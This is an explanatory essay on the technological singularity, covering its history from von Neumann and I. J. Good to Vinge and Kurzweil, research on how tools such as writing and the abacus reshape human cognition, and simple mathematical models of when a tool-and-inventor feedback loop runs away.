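# The Technological Singularity and the Feedback Loop Between Tools and Human Minds

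## The idea and its history

The technological singularity is a supposed point in history at which technical change becomes so fast, or so strange, that earlier models of human affairs stop working. Most arguments for it start from a loop in which people make tools, the tools change what people can think and do, and the changed people make better tools. Writers who expect a singularity hold that this loop speeds itself up until change becomes uncontrollable. Many add that nobody living before that point can foresee, or perhaps even imagine, what comes after it.

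Computer design shows the loop at work. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and built them by hand. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil pointed out in *Kurzweil's Law* (2004) that by the early 2000s engineers designed new computers at workstations, existing machines worked out many details of the next generation, and automated factories built it with little human intervention. An engineer with a workstation can lay out a circuit that would take more than a lifetime to draw by hand, and that circuit goes into a faster workstation. Engineer and machine together have more inventive ability than the engineer alone, meaning that they can produce useful new tools and ideas faster.

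The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, describes a slower and wider version of the feedback loop. Better technology makes people healthier, richer and better educated, which makes them more likely to invent things that improve technology further. Most people would accept either case as a description of the last century, but they disagree about how far such a loop can go.

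### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" came into the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and computer science. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. The sentence is famous, but it is Ulam's summary of one conversation and leaves open who chose the word. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) later presented it as a direct quotation from von Neumann.

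The phrase also has a technical meaning that both men knew well. In complex analysis, a function that goes to infinity in an orderly way at a point has a "pole" there. Near an essential singularity, a function repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Perhaps neither man meant the word that strictly in a dinner conversation, but if they did, it fits a loss of foresight better than infinite speed.

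The work von Neumann published under his own name is more sober. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, written less than two years before his death, von Neumann (1955) said that technology was still accelerating and called progress in automatic control and communication "explosive". But he argued that human reaction times and habits fix the pace of most activities, so faster technology had mainly spread operations over larger areas and had done much less to shorten them. He thought this expansion would soon reach the limit set by the size of the Earth, and that "nobody can say" how the resulting crisis would end. The essay describes acceleration, an outside limit and a failure of foresight, but not superhuman minds.

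The British statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine could take over the inventor's role. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched the steps. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and spending a little more would produce one with that of the baby Newton. They would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. By "explosive" Good meant far faster than any science had ever advanced.

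The third version of the idea is the most widely cited. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argues that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and people would not need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

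"Unquestionably" is too strong, because Good's premises don't specify how much better each new machine would be or how long it would take to build. Suppose the first redesign brings a 10 per cent improvement, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Good did answer a different objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man when the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good guessed in reply that if anyone could build such a machine, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one, which is at least a claim about the size of the gain.

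Good also expected that, until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, the best intellectual work would come from people and computers in very close partnership, with the computer supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He thought the achievements of these partnerships would attract money for further development. In 1962 he had already proposed that if machine intelligence had a limit, which he thought unlikely, the explosion might come instead from specially bred men and women, who might then find a way past the machines' limit too.

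Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the singularity its popular form at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In that paper Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes:

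- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The interface between person and computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the awakened computer leaves out human minds. A network includes its users, a close interface extends one person, and the biological route at least starts from a human brain. Vinge called the approach through people intelligence amplification, which means raising human intellectual performance with tools, networks or biology instead of building separate machine minds. He thought it would be much easier than pure artificial intelligence because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Of the intelligence amplification projects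 he listed, he judged that the Internet, used as a combined human and machine tool, was advancing fastest and might reach a singularity first.

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. The difference matters for a feedback loop that runs through human minds. Ordinary people with better and better tools would be enough for von Neumann's version, but they would be enough for Vinge's only if the tools at some stage made them superhuman, and it is hard to say what would count as superhuman. In 1993 Vinge himself thought that a PhD with a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence, yet he clearly did not think the singularity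 had happened.

Kurzweil returned to progress in general and proposed a law of accelerating returns. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argues that any evolutionary process uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. He also describes a second feedback, in which people put more money into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and the exponential rate itself rises. Progress from a single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve that is slow at first, then steep, then flat. When it flattens, according to Kurzweil, engineers move to a new method and overall progress continues.

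His best evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Calculating speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He estimated that the "rate of progress" for technology as a whole doubled about every ten years, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. Counting ten years at twice that pace, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times gives 20,460, though a smooth doubling gives nearer 15,000. The arithmetic is fine, but nobody can measure years of progress the way they can measure calculations per dollar.

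Kurzweil also expects the loop to extend to human minds, with people becoming "vastly smarter as we merge with our technology". He forecasts that this merger will multiply human intelligence a billionfold by 2045, a prediction that *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes critically.

### Three senses of "singularity"

By this point the one word was doing three jobs.

The term "singularity" can mean only accelerating change, which is how Kurzweil mainly uses it. He calls the singularity the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth, but says that "the growth rates remain finite". Growth at a constant percentage rate never reaches infinity, and neither does growth in his version, where the percentage rate itself rises exponentially. The curve looks vertical only to people living in its earlier, slower part.

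Heylighen also uses "singularity" in a mathematical sense, to mean the point at which an otherwise finite and continuous function becomes infinite. Hyperbolic growth formulas, in which the percentage growth rate rises with size, reach such a point at a definite future date. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, the formula must fail by then. It doesn't predict what happens instead, which could be a new kind of society or could just as well be a levelling off.

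"Singularity" can also mean a limit to what anyone can foresee, which is how Vinge used it. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he took the word from mathematics, where it means a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and from physics, where it means a place where the rules change. He described what comes beyond as "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before.

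Writers often switch between these meanings. *Machines of Loving Grace* explains that the name comes from a function shooting off toward infinity, and that here the function is the rate of progress. Its next sentence describes Kurzweil's trend as exponential, but an exponential curve has a finite value at every finite time. Heylighen moves within a page from an infinite value in a formula to a future system so intelligent that "we at present simply cannot imagine" it. The second idea may be right, but the formula doesn't support it.

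Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, complained about the same confusion and sorted the believers into three schools. His "accelerating change" and "event horizon" correspond to Kurzweil's and Vinge's uses of the word. He replaces the infinite formula with Good's intelligence explosion, which is more a mechanism than a meaning of the word. He argues that the three positions support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Someone who extends the present trend in computer chips to the year 2099, through the arrival of minds smarter than ours, contradicts Vinge, who holds that nobody can forecast past that arrival. That person also contradicts Good, because minds that run at the speed of transistors should make progress faster than the old trend predicts.

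### The argument in five claims

Without the ambiguous word, the case for a runaway loop between tools and minds rests on four claims.

1. Tools raise inventive ability.
2. Greater inventive ability yields better tools.
3. The gain per round does not shrink too fast.
4. Nothing outside the loop holds it back.

If all four hold, change runs away. Many writers then add a claim of a different kind.

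5. Present minds cannot foresee what changed or greater minds will make.

In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart built a research programme on the claim that tools raise inventive ability. The workstation that designs its successor illustrates both this claim and a second one, that greater inventive ability produces better tools. Together they give positive feedback, a process whose output increases its own rate. Positive feedback need not run away, as the series of ever smaller redesigns shows, so the outcome depends mostly on the size of the gain per round. Yudkowsky states the condition for a runaway by comparison with nuclear fission: each improvement must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Vinge took seriously the possibility that this condition fails. In his 2005 notes he suggested a mock law that the effectiveness of software grows only with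 the logarithm of the power of the hardware it runs on. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same fixed amount, so going from a million units to two million would add no more than going from one to two. In 1993 he had pictured the result as a stall in computer design itself, with hardware levelling off because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of the design work. He thought people would remember the period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

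The claim that nothing outside the loop holds it back concerns bottlenecks, slow steps that limit a whole process however fast the other steps become. Von Neumann pointed to one bottleneck, human reaction times, and to another outside limit, the finite size of the Earth. Physical construction may be a third. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a recent restatement of Good's argument, divides the machine version of the loop into software, chip technology and chip production, and places the longest delays in production, which requires new factories. Governments might also intervene, but Vinge doubted that they could stop the loop, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.

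The claim about foresight does not depend on any of this. Suppose biologists find a way to raise human intelligence a great deal, but the improved people find no way to raise it again, so the loop stops after one round. People alive today might still have no idea what the improved people would build or want. Vinge's own position comes close to this. In an email discussion that the economist Robin Hanson passed on in *Singularity* (1998), Vinge reduced his view to two points: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress it brings would be harder for people to understand. Neither point is about the speed of change. Another message from that exchange, also headed *Singularity*, quotes him as calling near-vertical change "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence.

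A process can also run away and remain predictable. Physicists can calculate in advance how a nuclear chain reaction will multiply, for example. Kurzweil takes roughly this view of technology. He expects change fast enough to rupture history, yet he puts dates on it and holds that people now can make "meaningful statements" about life afterwards. He might be right about quantities but wrong about what life will be like, because a forecaster can know what a calculation will cost in thirty years without knowing what anyone will use it for. A slowdown in research would therefore be evidence against runaway change but would not affect the claim that people cannot foresee what comes after.

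## How tools change what a mind can do

Long before computers, people used tools for thinking such as writing, numerals and the abacus. Learning to use such a tool lets a person do things they could not do before. The change may be in the brain, in a skill the person keeps when the tool is gone, or only in what the person and the tool do together. The argument for a runaway loop depends on people inventing faster, which does not necessarily follow from doing a particular task better.

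### A person with tools as one system

Engelbart, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute in California, gave an early and unusually clear account of what improves when somebody gets a better tool. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) he pointed out that nobody meets a complicated problem with bare native ability. Somebody with good eyes, hands and wits who grew up in a society without cars cannot drive through traffic, because that person lacks things a driver's culture supplies. Engelbart sorted these into four kinds:

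- Artifacts are physical objects, including objects for handling symbols, such as pencils.
- Language covers the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols that stand for them.
- Methodology means the procedures and strategies a person uses to reach a goal.
- Training makes the person skilled enough with artifacts, language and methods for them to be of use.

Engelbart used the term "H-LAM/T system" for a trained human together with the language, artifacts and methodology that person uses. On this view, the system gets smarter, while the brain itself may stay unchanged. He at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplification" but later accepted it in a special sense. He wrote in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963) that this sense "does not imply any attempt to increase native human intelligence".

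Engelbart's main example was an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like scanner. When the writer sweeps the scanner over an old passage, the machine retypes it. The direct gain is only less retyping, but the writer can now put down thoughts in any order, rearrange them later, and keep files that used to be too much trouble. Those files in turn make more complicated ways of working practical. A small improvement to a basic task therefore affects all the work built on it. If he is right, a test of the machine in its first week would miss most of the benefit, which comes as people reorganise their work.

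Engelbart also suspected that the physical means of handling symbols shape a culture's language and thinking. He tried this out by making the means worse, which was easier than making them better. He reasoned that creatures with brains as good as ours could have evolved where the neatest writing tool was as clumsy as a brick, so he and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick. *Augmenting Human Intellect* reports that the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization" took 7 seconds on a typewriter, 20 seconds in ordinary handwriting and 65 seconds with the brick. Writing larger with the brick cut the time to 42 seconds.

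At those speeds, 3,000 such words would take 50 minutes to type, nearly two and a half hours to write by hand and almost eight hours to write with the brick. Engelbart inferred that people in the brick world would calculate less, write fewer long arguments and try fewer new concepts, and that some would give up trying to understand things. His inference is plausible, but the demonstration measured only writing speed, using one sentence and a writer who hadn't practiced with the brick. Engelbart himself said it gave only "a little intuitive substantiation" to his idea, and he left the brick out of the 1963 version.

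### Reading and the brain

Literacy is a much better test of whether a tool can change the brain. Writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a brain region devoted to it, so any such region must come from learning. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults for *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. Ten could not read, 22 had never gone to school but had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned at school as children. Most earlier studies had compared schooled with unschooled people, so they could not separate the effects of reading from those of the rest of schooling. Eleven of the schooled readers came from the same social and economic background as the people who could not read.

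In the scanner, people looked at written sentences, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards, and listened to speech. The better they read, the more strongly a patch low in the left visual cortex responded to letters. Reading performance accounted for nearly half of the variation between people in that response. Written sentences also activated the brain's network for spoken language, but only in people who could read.

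In the planum temporale, a region that processes the sounds of language, the response to spoken sentences was roughly twice as strong in readers as in people who could not read, even though there was no text to look at. This fits older findings that learning to read lets people pick out and manipulate single speech sounds. Almost all the effects also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults.

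In the patch that responds to letters, faces produced a slightly weaker response in readers than in illiterate people from the same background. Dehaene and colleagues had expected this, because they think reading takes over cortex that used to do other visual work. But the points that responded most strongly to faces did not change, and the weaker response appeared mainly in people who had learned to read as children. The team suggested that good readers might be worse at recognising faces, but did not test this.

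Comparisons of this kind are weakened by the other differences between adults who can read and those who cannot. Dehaene's team found that some stronger responses to faces and houses were associated more with living in a city than with being able to read. A randomised trial avoids this problem. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, randomly assigned five-year-olds to thirty hours of lessons over two weeks, either in letters and their sounds or in spoken language. They recorded the magnetic fields of the children's brains before and after the lessons.

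The children who studied letters learned them, and the two kinds of lesson changed the visual cortex differently. But the response to words rose only slightly in the letter group, by an amount that could easily be chance. Most of the difference came from a fall in the other group, which nobody had predicted. Words also did not gain at the expense of faces, since children in the letter group whose response to words rose more tended to show a larger rise for faces too. So lessons can change the brain within two weeks, but two weeks is too short to produce a region that prefers words.

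Learning to read seems to change a child's brain within a school year. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year at school. A patch of cortex that had been only weakly selective for any kind of picture became selective for words, while responses to other kinds of picture stayed mostly the same.

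Reading seems to reorganise brain tissue more than add to it. *Why did humans surpass all other primates* describes a study in which researchers counted neurons in the hippocampal region, which is important for memory, and found no difference between men with at most four years of schooling and men with at least eight. The researchers also point to a brain-scanning study in which people who learned to read as adults had more grey matter in several areas than illiterate people, though that could come from richer connections between the same number of neurons.

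### Skills that stay and skills that go

Children who learn to calculate by sliding beads on an abacus can, with practice, calculate without it by imagining the beads, a technique called mental abacus. The psychologists Michael Frank and David Barner (2012) studied trained children in India and concluded that they hold the imagined abacus in visual memory, column by column. Doing a verbal task at the same time disrupted their calculations much less than it disrupted those of untrained people. The children had learned a way to handle exact numbers that hardly depends on language.

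Barner and colleagues (2016) then tested how far the benefit goes. In a three-year randomised trial, they compared abacus lessons with extra lessons in ordinary mathematics among 204 Indian schoolchildren, aged five to seven at the start. The abacus group learned a fast new method for one kind of problem and became better at arithmetic, but their working memory and other basic mental capacities did not improve. The children who started with better spatial memory benefited most from the training.

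David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, calls a tool complementary if it leaves a skill behind when it is taken away, and competitive if it does the work in place of the skill. The abacus is complementary because expert users can still calculate without one. A pocket calculator is competitive because people who lose it are no better at arithmetic than before they used it, and may be worse for lack of practice. Krakauer draws the same contrast between maps and satellite navigation, since reading maps teaches people to picture the layout of a place.

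Both competitive and complementary tools count towards a loop between tools and minds. A person with a working calculator solves more problems, so Engelbart's system has improved. The difference between the two kinds of tool matters when the tool fails, or when somebody has to check its answers or design the next one. A competitive tool could speed up the present round of the loop but slow down the next if engineers lost the skills they need to improve their tools. Studies of AI users have since made this worry more pressing. A tool's effect also depends on how people use it. A student can use a calculator to avoid arithmetic or to find patterns in a thousand sums that would have taken a week by hand.

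### Otto's notebook

Some tools let people do things they couldn't do alone, without changing their brains or any significant skill. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that in certain cases the tool is literally part of the person's mind. They began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players therefore rotate shapes on the screen to find out whether they fit, instead of working it out in their heads.

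The paper became famous for a thought experiment about two people, Inga and Otto. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook. They limit this claim to resources that are used as Otto uses his notebook. He always has it with him, finds things in it easily, trusts it automatically and wrote down the entries because he had accepted them as true, although Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last condition is necessary.

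The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that this confuses being connected to a mental process with being part of one. Marks in a notebook mean something only because people agree on how to read them, while real thoughts, Adams and Aizawa think, have meaning of their own. Human memory also has patterns that notebooks lack, such as better recall of the beginning and end of a list than of the middle. Clark replied that his argument depends on what the notebook does for Otto's beliefs and actions, not on mere connection. He added that a Martian whose memory worked quite differently would still remember things. This answers the point about lists, but if a roughly similar role is enough, it becomes hard to say where anybody's mind stops.

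The feedback loop works the same whether or not Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind. He gets to the museum either way, and Engelbart's framework requires only that the notebook belong to the system. Otto's case is also a poor example of rising ability, since the notebook only lets him do what Inga does without one.

### Thinking as a cultural inheritance

Tools can also affect minds from one generation to the next. Most psychologists accept that culture supplies much of what people think about. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture also supplies some of the mechanisms they think with. She takes reading as her model, since nobody inherits it genetically, yet it becomes a fast, automatic mental process with its own place in the brain. She believes that imitation, language and the ability to understand what other people are thinking develop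 in a similar way. On her account, genes contribute a powerful general ability to learn, a sociable temperament and a tendency to attend to other people, and children build the rest from what adults around them do.

A new sign language in Nicaragua provides some support for Heyes's view. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied deaf adults who had created the language, at a time when it still had few signs for mental states. These adults were bad at predicting what someone with a false belief would do, but they improved over the next two years as they learned such signs. However, some experiments suggest that babies can follow another person's false belief before they can talk, although several laboratories have failed to repeat those results. Heyes's view is still disputed, and it is weaker for language than for reading. If she is right, a culture can improve the mechanisms of thought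 in a few generations, without genetic change.

Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for inventions that build on earlier ones until no single person could have produced the result alone. Joseph Henrich (2004) wrote down a simple model of it. Everyone in a group of N people tries to copy the most skilled member. Most copies fall short, but copies vary, and now and then somebody surpasses the original by luck or by insight. The average skill of the group then changes in each generation by

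−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α measures how far a typical copy falls short and β how much copies vary. Skill rises only if the group is large enough. When α is seven times β, the group needs about 616 people. When α is nine times β, it needs about 4,550, and a smaller group will gradually lose the skill. Every brain in the model is the same, so inventive ability here belongs partly to the group. The logarithm also means that each doubling of the population adds the same fixed amount to progress, much as in Vinge's mock law for software.

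Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago. People there seem to have stopped making bone tools and some other equipment. Archaeologists disagree about how much the Tasmanians lost and whether population size explains it.

Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland (2012) simulated groups that could invent things from scratch, modify them, combine them and forget them. Accurate copying mattered most for accumulating inventions, and combination was essential, while invention from scratch mattered less. Writing may therefore have done more for invention by preserving what people knew than by making any writer think better. Combination looks most like a feedback loop because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 possible pairs, and twenty make 190. But most pairs are useless, and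 people have to spend time trying them.

### Whether people invent faster

A culture can improve its tools without its members understanding them any better. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) showed this with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. Participants could move weights along its spokes to make it go faster, and each passed the latest settings on to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chain, but later participants did no better than the first when tested on what made a wheel fast. In some chains people also passed on their theories, which were mostly too simple. The theories didn't speed up progress, and they narrowed what the next person tried. Good tools developed over a long history are therefore weak evidence that the people using them have become better inventors.

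More direct evidence comes from the First World War, which, together with a later boycott of German and Austrian scientists, cut many researchers off from recent foreign work. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) found that scientists whose fields had depended on research from abroad then published fewer papers in leading journals, and produced less research that earned Nobel nominations, than scientists whose fields had depended on research at home. Journals and libraries are tools, and losing some of their contents seems to have slowed discovery, although the scientists also lost personal contact with foreign colleagues. The study covers the supply of knowledge in one period, so it can't show whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

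Engelbart proposed to try that deliberately. In the research plan at the end of *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he recommended having four to six people build tools for their own programming and feed every useful result back into the work. He chose programmers partly because it is easy to test whether a program works, and partly because better programming would speed up the research. He thought this first stage "could probably spiral upwards indefinitely". The strategy became known as bootstrapping.

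Six years later, Engelbart had a laboratory that worked this way. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes twelve display stations running from one computer, with a keyboard and a new pointing device called the mouse. Most of the stations were in the offices of the researchers, who were also the subjects of the experiment. One of their methods is a small but complete example of the loop. They used the system to edit a file describing its own commands, and a program translated that description into a new working version of the system. They then used the new version to edit the next description.

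The group measured some parts of the system. The mouse beat the light pen and the joystick in tests of speed and accuracy, and a one-handed, five-key keypad became worth using after about five hours of practice. But Engelbart and English gave no figures for how much faster the whole group worked, and the latest version of the system had only just started running. His daughter Christina Engelbart, in *On Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ*, credits the strategy with more innovations "than probably any other computer lab ever has", but doesn't count them. She adds that the innovation stopped only when all the funding did, so an outside constraint halted the loop, however fast it had been running.

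The figures are missing because of how Engelbart planned the work. He expected the programmers to notice any headway without sophisticated measurement, and thought more scientific methods could wait until a year or so had passed without obvious gains. There were obvious gains, including the mouse. But it is much easier to see that a group works better than before than to see whether each round of tools helped it more than the last, which would have required measuring the gains from each round.

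## When a feedback loop runs away: the mathematics

Engelbart's group used its tools to improve its tools, which is positive feedback. A savings account also has positive feedback, since interest raises the balance and a higher balance earns more interest, but at a fixed rate it never runs away. The outcome depends on whether the percentage growth rate falls, stays the same or rises as the quantity grows.

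### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Write y for the size of something, such as the balance, and dy/dt for the speed at which it grows. For the savings account,

dy/dt = s·y

where s is the rate of interest. This is exponential growth. At 3 per cent a year the balance doubles in about 23 years, doubles again in the next 23, and so on.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses a more general law:

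dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y shows that the percentage growth rate is s·y^B. If B is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is negative, the rate falls as y grows. If B is positive, the rate rises as y grows, and growth is hyperbolic. To solve the equation, divide both sides by y^(1+B) and integrate from a starting value y0:

y = (y0^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

When B is above 0, the expression in brackets falls steadily as time passes, and y becomes infinite when that expression reaches zero. This happens at

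t = 1/(s·B·y0^B)

which is the finite-time singularity. Take B = 1, a starting value of 1 and an initial growth rate of 3 per cent. The first doubling takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3, the third 4.2, and each later one half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into 33 years, for the same reason that a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never adds up to more than one.

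Growth with ever-shorter doubling times does not always reach infinity at a finite date, however. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) models machines that design better machines. If the growth rate of their intelligence is proportional to the nth power of that intelligence, it reaches infinity at a finite date only when n is above 1. But if the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, successive doublings take times roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but the total time they take increases without limit, so intelligence remains finite at every date. The result is double-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself rises exponentially, as it does in Kurzweil's account of technology.

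### A model of tools and inventors

A small model can show where the loop between tools and minds falls among these cases. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are not estimates of anything. Let T stand for the stock of tools and M for inventive ability. The first equation describes how inventors produce tools:

dT/dt = a·M^α·T^φ

Here a is a constant. The exponent α measures how much faster tools appear when inventive ability rises. If α is 1, doubling M doubles the speed. The exponent φ measures how existing tools affect the next invention when M stays the same. It is positive if old tools help with new ones, and negative if people made the easy inventions first and left the hard ones. (These letters have nothing to do with those in Henrich's equation.) The second equation describes how tools raise inventive ability:

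M = c·T^β

If β is 0.5, people need four times the tools to become twice as inventive. Putting the second equation into the first gives

dT/dt = k·T^p, where p = φ + αβ and k = a·c^α

This is Roodman's law again, with p in place of 1+B. Growth is slower than exponential if p is below 1, exponential if p is exactly 1, and hyperbolic if p is above 1. The feedback is positive whenever p is above 0, because having more tools makes tools accumulate faster, but growth reaches infinity in a finite time only if p is above 1.

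Heylighen takes a model with the same structure from the historian Andrey Korotayev and colleagues. In this model, technology grows in proportion to population multiplied by existing technology, and population rises towards the level that technology can support. If population keeps up with that level, all three exponents are 1, so p is 2, well above the threshold.

This example starts T at 1 and uses k = 0.03 a year, φ = 0.5, α = 1 and three values of β. All three loops initially grow at 3 per cent a year.

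| β | p | T at year 10 | T at year 100 | T at year 300 | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.34 | 10 | about 170 | never |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 20 | about 8,100 | never |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.36 | 35 | about 10 billion | year 333 |

After ten years the largest and smallest values differ by little more than 1 per cent. Nobody measures anything like "the stock of tools" that accurately, so we could hardly tell from ten years of data which loop was running. The growth rates help only slightly more, because by then they are 2.8, 3.0 and 3.1 per cent. The difference is obvious after a century, but a forecaster would want to know much sooner.

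The date is also very sensitive to the exponent. With these numbers, growth becomes infinite after 1/(0.03 × (p − 1)) years, which is 333 years if p is 1.1 and 3,333 years if p is 1.01. Someone who measured β as 0.5, give or take 0.1, could not tell whether growth would fade or become infinite within four centuries.

Steady exponential growth needs p to be exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. Similarly, Roodman argues that constant positive growth is generally impossible in larger models where technology, capital, population and education all feed one another. Such a system typically either shrinks or explodes. Constant growth appears when something outside the loop sets the pace. If M does not respond to tools but rises by 1 per cent a year because of population growth, then T's growth in the example above settles at 2 per cent a year. So a long record of steady growth might mean that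 the loop is weak and that something else is driving progress.

### Delays, ceilings and losses

The model assumes that people adapt to new tools at once. In practice, people have to learn the tools and, as Engelbart expected, reorganise their work. Suppose instead that each year M closes only 5 per cent of the gap between its present value and the value the tools would eventually support. In the third case, the model then reaches infinity in roughly year 600 instead of year 333.

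The delay does not change the condition for a runaway. *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) proves tests for equations in which the past affects the present with gradually fading weight. The tests check whether the total time the quantity needs to pass through every size is finite. For the model of tools and inventors, it is finite exactly when p is above 1. The tests also show that the delay cannot make the model reach infinity sooner, provided that M does not start above the level its tools support. In some other equations, a delay causes a blow-up that would not otherwise happen, and *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026) cites examples.

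A fixed delay, by contrast, can prevent T from reaching infinity at any finite date. Suppose that inventive ability depends on the tools of exactly twenty years ago, perhaps because only people who grew up with a tool use it well. Then the tools that already exist determine M for the next twenty years. If φ is 1 or less, T cannot reach infinity in that time, and the same argument applies to each twenty-year period that follows. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate still rises without limit, so people would see change keep accelerating.

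A ceiling on inventive ability limits growth much more than a delay does. Once M stops rising, only T^φ can speed up the growth of tools, and a runaway then requires φ above 1. Suppose that in the third case people can never become more than ten times as inventive as they were at the start. They reach that limit in year 106. By year 300, T is about 1,300 instead of 10 billion, and its percentage growth rate is falling.

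Whether M has a ceiling therefore matters a great deal, especially because economists who have tried to estimate φ mostly put it below 1. A society can raise its total inventive ability by having more inventors or better ones. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the most plausible models have diminishing returns to research, so that even steady growth needs a growing population. Growth can still be faster than exponential in these models if more output leads to more people, but that no longer happens where families stop growing as they get richer. Heylighen suggests that the loop now works through people's "human potential", such as their health and education, rather than their number, though he admits that human potential is hard to quantify. Education also seems unlikely to raise a person's inventive ability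 a thousandfold, but a tool that did part of the inventing might.

Growth must also outpace losses, because machines wear out and people forget skills. If 4 per cent of T disappears each year, the third loop shrinks from the start, because its growth begins at 3 per cent. It would have to start with about 18 times as many tools to grow at all. Henrich's small groups, which lose skills faster than they improve them, are in a similar position.

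Roodman shows that a tiny difference in starting conditions can determine whether an economy stays poor or eventually explodes. In two simulations he started population at 1 and set technology, capital and education at a much lower value. When that value was 0.03107, losses outweighed gains and the economy stayed poor. When it was 0.03117, a third of one per cent higher, the economy stagnated for a long time and then exploded. Roodman chose the higher figure to put the explosion around 1800, so the simulation isn't evidence of the date of the industrial revolution. It does show that a feedback loop can stagnate for thousands of years and then run away without any change in its rules.

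### Curves that level off

Many things that seem to grow exponentially follow a logistic curve instead:

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

K is the ceiling. While y is much smaller than K, the expression in brackets is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential. When y is 1 per cent of K, the percentage growth rate is only 1 per cent lower than it would be without a ceiling, for example 2.97 per cent a year instead of 3. The slowdown becomes obvious only when y is a substantial fraction of K. Growth in absolute terms is fastest when y is half of K and then declines.

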